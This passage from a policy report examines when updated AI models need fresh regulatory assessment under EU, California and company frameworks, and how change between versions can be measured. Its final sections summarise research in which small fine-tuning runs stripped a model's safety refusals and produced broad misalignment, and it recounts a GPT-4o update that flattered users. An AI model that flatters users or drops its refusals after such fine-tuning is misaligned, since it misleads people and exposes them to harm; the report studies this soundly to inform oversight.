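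For example, they would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier, so a regulator could concentrate its few experts on them and leave start-ups alone. They compare these companies to banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, but a language model on its developer's servers is closer to a financial product.

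Entity-based regulation can take forms other than certification. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify the duties, which could range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Between these extremes, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for this, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. Their answer is weaker on the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. They concede that rules for large companies might then be inadequate, but argue that the most advanced developers would still need special oversight. The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to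 require a definition of frontier models that is based on capabilities and changes over time. Such a definition would track the danger more closely, but would bring back the measurement problem.

### Hospitals that build their own models

Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA when it launched the Precertification pilot, argued in a 2026 opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres both develop and use. He argued that the law should neither regulate these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

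One option within such a framework would be to certify the medical centre. The centre employs the clinicians who use the model and can follow what happens to their patients, so it should notice some failures that a distant manufacturer would miss. But it would also be the model's developer, customer and inspector, and errors are harder to detect when a model is used at only one site because there are fewer cases.

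Other proposals for clinical AI focus more on the product. In a piece for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls for a federal office, funded by developer fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for generative AI medical devices because the maker is best equipped to evaluate them. By that reasoning, a medical centre that builds its own model should take on the same responsibility.

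### When a sound process releases an unsafe version

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after it did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. An auditor who checked only whether the company had run its planned tests might well have found nothing wrong, because none of those tests tracked flattery.

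Audits can also end up checking only paperwork. Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for handling risk, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The FDA found in its pilot that tracking how well processes worked was more informative than reading the procedures alone. The more mature companies could cite specific times their data had led them to improve a device. Auditors of AI developers could ask for similar evidence, such as releases the company delayed or cancelled because of a test result.

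The developer's interest in the outcome is a harder problem. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so its account may be unsympathetic. But while Boeing's unit members apply public airworthiness rules that Boeing cannot rewrite, an AI developer can often amend the safety framework it is supposed to follow. An auditor can then confirm that the developer followed its rules even if those rules have become weaker.

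Supporters of process certification can reply that regulators can supplement the audit with spot checks of individual updates. Suppose a developer releases 100 updates a year and wrongly treats five of them as harmless. A regulator that examines ten at random has about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and would have to examine 45 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Choosing the riskiest-looking updates should improve the odds. Even so, ten spot checks a year are better at exposing a careless developer than at stopping a particular bad release.

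A regulator can also withdraw authority it has delegated and return it gradually. The FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of the work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. These certificates cover individual aircraft rather than design changes, so the parallel with model updates is imperfect. The FAA could withdraw Boeing's authority because it had inspectors who could take over the work. An AI regulator without comparable staff could only halt a developer's updates, including urgent security fixes, or let them continue unchecked.

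Another option is to give the task to an industry body with legal powers. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation now under consideration within the US executive branch. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, and the article proposes to address this by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the agency. Competitors would have some reason to expose one another's shortcuts, but they would also share an interest in rules that are cheap to meet.

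Incident reports provide a check on results that audits of procedure lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, supports letting companies design their own risk management while government verifies their claims. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports could eventually show whether developers with certified processes cause less harm than others. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI, so the central assumption of process certification is plausible but largely untested.

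## Legal tests for when a changed system needs a new assessment

A regulator that certifies a developer's process still has to decide which changes the developer may not release without approval. The EU and California use different tests. Under the EU AI Act, the test for high-risk systems is whether a change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For general-purpose models that another company modifies, the European Commission relies largely on the amount of computing power used for the change. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves large developers to decide when a model qualifies.

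### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Most systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III are also high-risk, including many in hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

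Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* reproduces, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modify its assessed purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the owner sells the modified system or keeps using it.

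A change of purpose is usually the easier of these to recognise. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department reconfigures the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. It is less sure about a retailer that only extends the original system to every job it advertises, because the use stays in the same category but the system affects many more people.

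Effects on compliance are harder to judge, partly because the Act has two versions of the test. Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses "may affect" instead, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A recital explains a law but cannot override its articles, so the narrower wording in Article 3(23) should prevail. The difference is large for a neural network, because almost any retraining may affect compliance and only tests can show whether it has.

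Even test results may not show whether a changed system needs a new assessment. Suppose a hiring tool agrees with a panel of recruiters on 85 percent of all applications and 84 percent of those from people over 50, and retraining changes these figures to 87 and 79 percent. The Act sets no numerical limit for either figure. The provider could argue that the tool has improved and still complies, while a rejected 55-year-old applicant could argue that the change has affected compliance with the rules on bias. CERRE suggests that the Commission should count significant changes in bias, robustness or interpretability as well as in ordinary performance, which would favour the applicant if a five-point drop is significant.

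Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, a modified product counts as new if the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and the hazard has changed or the risk has risen. On that approach, an update that improves results for everyone would need no new assessment. The provider also need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. As with aircraft software, this saves much less work when the model is retrained.

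To find out whether retraining has affected compliance, a provider has to run most of the tests that a new assessment would require. Whether the law requires a new assessment therefore matters most when someone else reviews the results. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance without an independent body. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, decides whether an update is substantial and, if it is, carries out the new assessment itself. A national authority can challenge the decision later, but only if it learns about the update.

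### Changes that the provider planned

Because the definition leaves out changes that the provider foresaw or planned, a provider can avoid reassessment by describing future updates in the original assessment. Article 43(4) adds that changes to a system that keeps learning after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them. CERRE concludes that the learning has to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

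The exemption covers only systems that "continue to learn", which the recital describes as adapting automatically. A locked model that engineers retrain every quarter may not qualify. Its provider would have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned the retraining from the start.

This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that nobody has to authorise the plan for a hiring tool. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could list retraining, new models and new tools as planned changes and later argue that nothing was unforeseen. An authority could reply that a provider cannot have assessed a change it described only in general terms. The authority would have the better argument, at least for systems that learn in use, because the recital makes assessment a condition of the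 exemption. Until a court or the Commission confirms this, a provider has an incentive to describe planned changes broadly.

### Who becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on such a system or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. In CERRE's example, the retailer would have to get the promotion tool through a conformity assessment, and the vendor would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

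The vendor would still have to help. An amendment of July 2026 specifies that this includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE found no rule directly requiring the modifier to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not learn that it owes help until somebody asks.

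A company can become a provider without altering any software. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks CVs; the new purpose is enough to make the company a provider. The position is less clear if HR staff merely use the office chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates, or if an AI agent with access to the company's files starts ranking applicants as one step in a larger task. The chat system never had a conformity assessment for any particular purpose, so there is no assessed baseline against which to measure the change.

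Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It does not mention notice of updates, so a provider that wants warning before its supplier replaces the model should ask for it in the contract.

### A planned update that upsets another system

CERRE gives a hospital example of a change that passes the legal test but causes problems elsewhere. A large hospital uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. Each has been through its own conformity assessment and performs acceptably on its own.

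Before surgery, System A estimates a patient's risk of a major complication or death within 30 days. System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, with more cautious ones for patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward afterwards. It uses tight alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and loose ones for low-risk patients, so that nurses don't get too many false alarms. System D helps staff allocate beds and decide on discharges, based partly on C's estimate of the probability that a patient will deteriorate.

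A's vendor then recalibrates A on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the update in a change control plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A now corresponds to a different mix of patients than it did when the other vendors validated B and C, so C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

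Suppose that A used to overestimate the risk for older patients. An 80-year-old whose score was 6 percent now gets a more accurate 4 percent, which is below the hospital's 5 percent cutoff for high risk. C therefore alerts a nurse when the patient's heart rate reaches 130 instead of 110. C's vendor chose the higher threshold for a low-risk group made up mostly of younger people, whose hearts speed up more when they deteriorate. A's old error protected the 80-year-old by keeping the threshold at 110. Now the patient could deteriorate without setting off the alarm, and D might then recommend an early discharge.

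None of the vendors has made a substantial modification, because A's change was planned and the other systems have not changed. An aircraft manufacturer would be expected to catch the effect of A's change on the other systems through data flow analysis, and one applicant is responsible for the whole aircraft. In the hospital, four vendors are each responsible for one part. The hospital connected the parts but may not know how A's scores are about to shift.

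CERRE does not settle who should be responsible. A workable arrangement would be for A's vendor to report, before release, how many patients would change risk class, and for the hospital to run C on stored records with the new scores. Neither step requires anyone to determine that a substantial modification has occurred.

The Act's closest provision is Article 72, on post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems. These duties apply whether or not anyone has modified the system, so C's vendor should be monitoring for a decline like this one. But the vendor would detect it only after the update had reached patients, and would rely partly on data that the hospital chose to share.

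### Dates and missing guidance

Providers do not yet have to comply with the high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They also dropped a planned mandatory template for post-market monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

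A different test applies to systems already on the market when the rules take effect. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model before the deadline, it can go on selling others without meeting the new requirements until it makes a "significant change" to the design. It is unclear from the regulation's recital on the subject whether retraining changes the design. If it does, a provider has a reason not to update a model whose performance is drifting, because a worthwhile improvement would trigger all the obligations.

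The Commission's guidance is also late. Its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk missed their deadline of 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which arrived in May, cover only classification and leave providers' obligations to later documents. The guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June.

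CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as EU guidance on medical device software does. It also cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The draft's test is whether a software update brings new threats, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The same method could work for AI if it also covered bias and accuracy.

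CERRE wants routine updates generally to stay outside the regime, perhaps with a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and all would gain from a lenient rule. Still, CERRE makes a fair argument that a provider that fears a new assessment may put off a useful correction.

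The guidelines also need to define when an updated version counts as released. Developers often send some users' requests to a new version and compare the results. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows such tests with safeguards that include a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE found no equivalent route for general-purpose models. If every trial counts as a release, a developer has to finish its assessment before running even a small trial that might expose a problem. But exempting all trials would let a developer expose millions of people to an unassessed version by calling it a test.

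### General-purpose models: one lifecycle and the one-third rule

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Their main duties are to document their models and, for models that pose systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk. The Act does not specify how much someone must modify a model to create a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this, and they treat the original developer very differently from others who modify the model.

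For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the initial training on vast amounts of data, and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If the developer builds three commercial releases on one pre-training run, they legally count as one model, even if their names and behavior differ. This avoids arguments about version numbers. It also means that the developer's duties continue through each change and don't restart with a later release.

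Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

Very few modifications come close. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

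operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 10²⁵. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so a company would have to do this almost 17,000 times to reach the threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

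The one-third figure is only an indicator, and Orrick notes that other factors could also make a change significant. The guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together, so Orrick advises companies to track them. If the original model has systemic risk, a modified version over the threshold is presumed to have it too, and whoever modified it must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

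Below the threshold, responsibility is uncertain. Orrick infers that unless the modifier markets the model under its own name, responsibility stays with the original provider, which may know nothing about the change. Orrick recommends contracts that require licensees to report their modifications and allow the provider to audit them. That could work for a few business customers, but it is much less practical for a model that anyone can download, and a provider that imposes too many restrictions could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

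### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets additional commitments for developers that update their own models. Signatories agree to keep their documentation current, including for updated versions of the same model. For models with systemic risk, they also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

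Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe this justification no longer holds. One such ground is a material change in what the model can do or how it tends to behave, which can come from further training, access to new tools or more computing power while the model is answering. If a signatory made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

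This is a better test of safety than the one-third rule because it depends on behaviour and covers changes that involve no training. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it can judge only what it measures. If the Code had existed when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the company could have concluded in good faith that nothing material had changed.

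### California's "substantially modified version"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

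SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The state can enforce the developer's definition by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework. The developer can change the definition as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. From 2027 California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to several of the law's definitions each year, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

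Letting each developer set its own criterion has advantages. The developer knows which changes matter for its own models, and outsiders can criticise a published criterion. But one company might adopt a numerical trigger and another a vague promise to consider significant gains in capability. The same update could then require a report from the first company but not the second.

Earlier disputes suggest how developers might use the latitude. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models, saying it was not a frontier model. A few weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the release was experimental. Both companies were then acting under voluntary commitments. SB 53 makes OpenAI's argument harder to use for any model above the law's computing threshold. Google's argument may still work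 in some cases, because the law does not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment.

An early complaint under SB 53 concerned an update's safeguards rather than a missing report. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. A developer's criterion for substantial modification could lead to a similar dispute over how a company interprets its own rule.

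New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and the law takes effect in January 2027. In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues also count Illinois among the states with a framework modelled on SB 53. They say the level of detail in developers' frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. This choice is especially important for updates because the framework contains the only working definition of a substantial modification.

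The federal government has a voluntary testing framework for frontier models, but CBS News reported in September 2026 that it was unpublished. It is not publicly known whether a company that submits a model for testing is expected to resubmit it after an update.

### The same updates under each test

The table starts with a hiring tool that a vendor built on another company's language model. The columns for general-purpose models and SB 53 show what the same kind of change would mean for the developer of the underlying model. Both columns are for a model large enough to fall under SB 53 and a developer that has signed the EU Code.

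The tests differ most over new tools and new system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Neither requires training, so neither counts as a change under the one-third measure, even if the tools let a model that could previously only write text send emails or run code. Learning in use raises a different problem in California, where developers must report when they deploy a version. If a model changes a little every hour, there is no obvious moment when a version is deployed.

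| Update | EU high-risk system | EU general-purpose model | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining | No new assessment if the provider planned it and results stay within the assessed limits. Otherwise it depends on whether compliance is affected. | Still the same model. New risk assessment before release if capabilities or behaviour change materially. Another company doing the retraining becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the one-third rule indicates. | New report if the change is substantial under the developer's own criterion |
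| Swapped underlying model | Probably substantial if unplanned and the swap significantly alters accuracy or bias | A model from a new pre-training run has its own duties. The hiring tool's vendor does not become a model provider by switching to it. | The developer reports on a new frontier model. The vendor has no duty to report. |
| New system prompt | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance or changes the purpose | No training compute, so the one-third rule does not register it. The Code applies if behaviour changes materially. | Unclear, because the weights are the same |
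| Added tools | Likely to be substantial if unplanned and the system can act with more autonomy | No training compute. The Code names new tools as a possible reason to update the model report. | Unclear, unless the developer's criterion covers tools |
| Learning in use | Exempt within limits that the provider set and assessed in advance | Still the same model if its developer runs the learning. The Code applies once a change is material. | Unclear when a new version is deployed |

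## Measuring how far a model has changed: compute, capability and behaviour

Words such as "substantial" and "material" don't specify anything engineers can measure. A developer or regulator needs a quantity to compare with a threshold to apply them consistently, ideally one that takes much less work to obtain than the review it would trigger. Developers have mostly used the computing power and time that went into an update. The alternatives are to measure what the model can do or how its individual answers change.

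### Compute and time in company policies

For several years Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used compute and time to measure how far a model had changed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company compared each model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed for dangerous capabilities. A new assessment was due if the model was "notably more capable", which meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The officer responsible for the policy could also order one. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

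Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. If a developer doubles the computing power and also finds a training method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic described the measurement of effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of later improvements, so it counted them in calendar months, which treated six months of trivial patches the same as six months of breakthroughs.

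The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late under that rule, and that it extended the interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. That is a respectable reason, but it is based on how long good tests take rather than how fast models change. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, while Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress. The spread suggests that all three multiples were educated guesses.

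Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no multiple. The company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also switched to relying on judgement in their 2025 frameworks, which were still current in December 2025 according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by the evaluation organisation METR. The overview found that nine of twelve published company policies dealt with the timing or frequency of evaluations.

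| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | What a minor update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | No further testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The calendar, or a public model significantly more capable than any already analysed | Coverage in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold which existing safeguards do not address | Nothing, unless the gain in capability is unexpectedly large or new features make the earlier reports inapplicable |
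| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | The first external release of a frontier model, then meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Nothing, if the developer considers the gains immaterial |

In the three newer policies, the developer has to judge whether capability has risen before it knows whether a full assessment is due. Anthropic's schedule limits the damage from a wrong judgement, since every public model is due to be covered within months. But a Risk Report covers only the models on public release on a single date, so a version released and withdrawn between two reports might appear in neither. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users lasted only days, which is short enough to fall between two such reports.

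Comparing new models with a company's strongest models also misses mid-range upgrades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, describes the company's most capable Sonnet model. The model does not advance Anthropic's overall capability frontier, so the off-cycle trigger would not apply. Yet Anthropic rated its alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

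Anthropic found this out because it tests models before release even when the policy does not require a separate risk analysis. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This resembles the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices. The argument needs the alignment finding because a model can be less capable than its comparator and still behave worse.

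### Comparing capability profiles

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues treat change in behaviour as one factor in deciding whether a modified model is legally new. The size of the change should count the same whether it came from a planned release or from learning in use.

Their preferred measure is the distance between two capability profiles. A profile lists a model's scores on four broad cognitive abilities. Evaluators grade test questions by how much of each ability they demand, and a model's score reflects the level of difficulty it can handle. If C is the old profile and D the new one, the two main ways of measuring the distance are

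L1 distance = |C₁ − D₁| + |C₂ − D₂| + |C₃ − D₃| + |C₄ − D₄|

maximum distance = the largest of those four differences

Suppose an update changes a model's scores from (3.0, 2.5, 4.0, 3.5) to (3.2, 2.5, 4.6, 3.4). The absolute changes are 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the L1 distance is 0.9 and the maximum distance is 0.6.

The maximum distance is useful for checking that no single ability has moved too far. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it registers every change and because the distances of successive updates can be added up. The sum equals the distance from the original model only if no ability reverses direction. Suppose the next update lowers the third score from 4.6 to 4.1 and leaves the others unchanged. Its L1 distance is 0.5, which brings the running total to 1.4, but the resulting model is only 0.4 away from the original.

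This flaw is tolerable because the running total can overstate the distance from the original but never understate it. At worst, a developer that adds up its updates will order a review too early. It can avoid the problem by measuring each version against the last one that had a full review, which is sounder anyway if small changes might accumulate.

A more serious weakness for safety purposes is that L1 ignores direction and treats all abilities alike. A model that loses 0.2 on each of the four abilities has moved as far as one that gains 0.8 on a single ability, though the second is much more likely to have a dangerous new skill. Four broad scores may also miss a narrow skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a model that improves at only a few specific tasks would not count as new on this measure. A model fine-tuned on virology papers could be such a case, and regulators would probably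 want to know about it.

### Comparing answers one at a time

Evaluators can instead put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which Goel and other machine-learning researchers introduced in 2025 to compare pairs of models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, and CAPA corrects for this:

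CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement, in its simplest form, is the share of multiple-choice questions on which both versions pick the same option. The expected agreement is the share that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA of 1 means the versions always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

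Take two versions that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, and they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the versions actually agree on 80 percent of questions, then

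CAPA = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

On a test of 1,000 questions, the old and new versions might both answer 700 correctly and give the same wrong answer to 100. Of the remaining 200, the old version alone gets 100 right and the new version alone gets the other 100 right. Both versions are 80% accurate, but the update has broken the 100 answers that only the old version gets right. Engineers call such losses negative flips.

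The full form of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel's team found that this form predicts what happens when one model grades another or learns from its answers better than simpler measures do. When used to compare versions of the same model, however, it can make an unchanged model look like an unrelated one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 on every question and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)², which is again 0.653. That equals the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0.

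A regulator using the full form would first need to compare the old version with itself, then judge the new version against that score. The simple form doesn't need this baseline if the model's answers are the same on every run. Outside testers who can see a model's answers but not its probabilities can use only the simple form.

### Why the two measures can disagree

If the gains and losses in the example with 100 negative flips were spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the capability profile would not change, because it depends on the success rate at each level of difficulty, but CAPA would fall to 0.42. A hospital that had learned which of the old version's answers to distrust would have good reason to care about that fall.

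A model's capability score can also jump when few of its answers change. Suppose a new version repeats the old version's answers to 960 of the 1,000 questions, 860 of them correct. Of the 40 hardest questions, the old version got 4 right. The new version gets those 4 and another 32 right, and repeats the old wrong answers to the other 4. The versions agree on 96.8 percent of the test and CAPA is about 0.86, which looks like a modest update. But the new version can now answer most questions at a level of difficulty where the old one usually failed, so its capability score could rise sharply. If those 40 questions concerned the design of pathogens, that rise would matter far more than all the answers that stayed the same.

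Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for legal purposes because the EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks, and comparing answers across that range would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Evaluators could also reuse tests that the same research programme proposes for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. These are sensible reasons for using capability profiles to test whether a model is new, but weaker reasons for using them to test whether it is still safe.

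Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They regard choosing one as mainly a policy decision, and they lacked data on how many modified models would cross each possible threshold. Without a threshold, a developer cannot tell from a distance of 0.9 or a CAPA of 0.42 whether to contact the regulator.

As the study defines them, neither measure covers propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, an update might make a model stop refusing requests to write malware without changing its ability to write it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

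A single score for propensities might not help much, because an update can improve some and worsen others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the model's results on standard safety evaluations were broadly comparable to those of Opus 5 overall, but it did better in extended conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. An average would have hidden both changes. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm is safer, as in the feeding-tube detector's plan, where an overall gain could not make up for a loss in one group of patients.

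Safeguards outside the model can also affect the answers users get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat better prompts and added tools as changes to the system, not to the underlying model. If a developer switched such a safeguard off, users could suddenly get very different answers, but a comparison of models would show no change. A trigger for safety review therefore has to be based on measurements of the system that people use.

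### Small updates with wide effects

Developers could skip most of this measurement if small updates reliably had small effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several easily measured proxies for behavioural change, including money, compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights altered. They warn that these are hard to compare across methods, because some kinds of fine-tuning are more efficient than others. They also note that removing a skill or piece of knowledge from a model is much easier than adding one. If the same holds for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a very small update could destroy it.

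A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. In 2023 experiments reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share graded most harmful rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, brought the share to about 32 percent.

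GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and the ten training examples resembled the harm that followed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can also cause harmful behaviour unrelated to the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The team had picked those eight questions partly because they produced striking results. On a broader set of questions that the team fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

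One control experiment is especially strong evidence against using compute as a proxy for behavioural change. Betley's team trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer-security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. The two updates used nearly the same amount of data, compute and money, so no threshold on any of these could have distinguished them.

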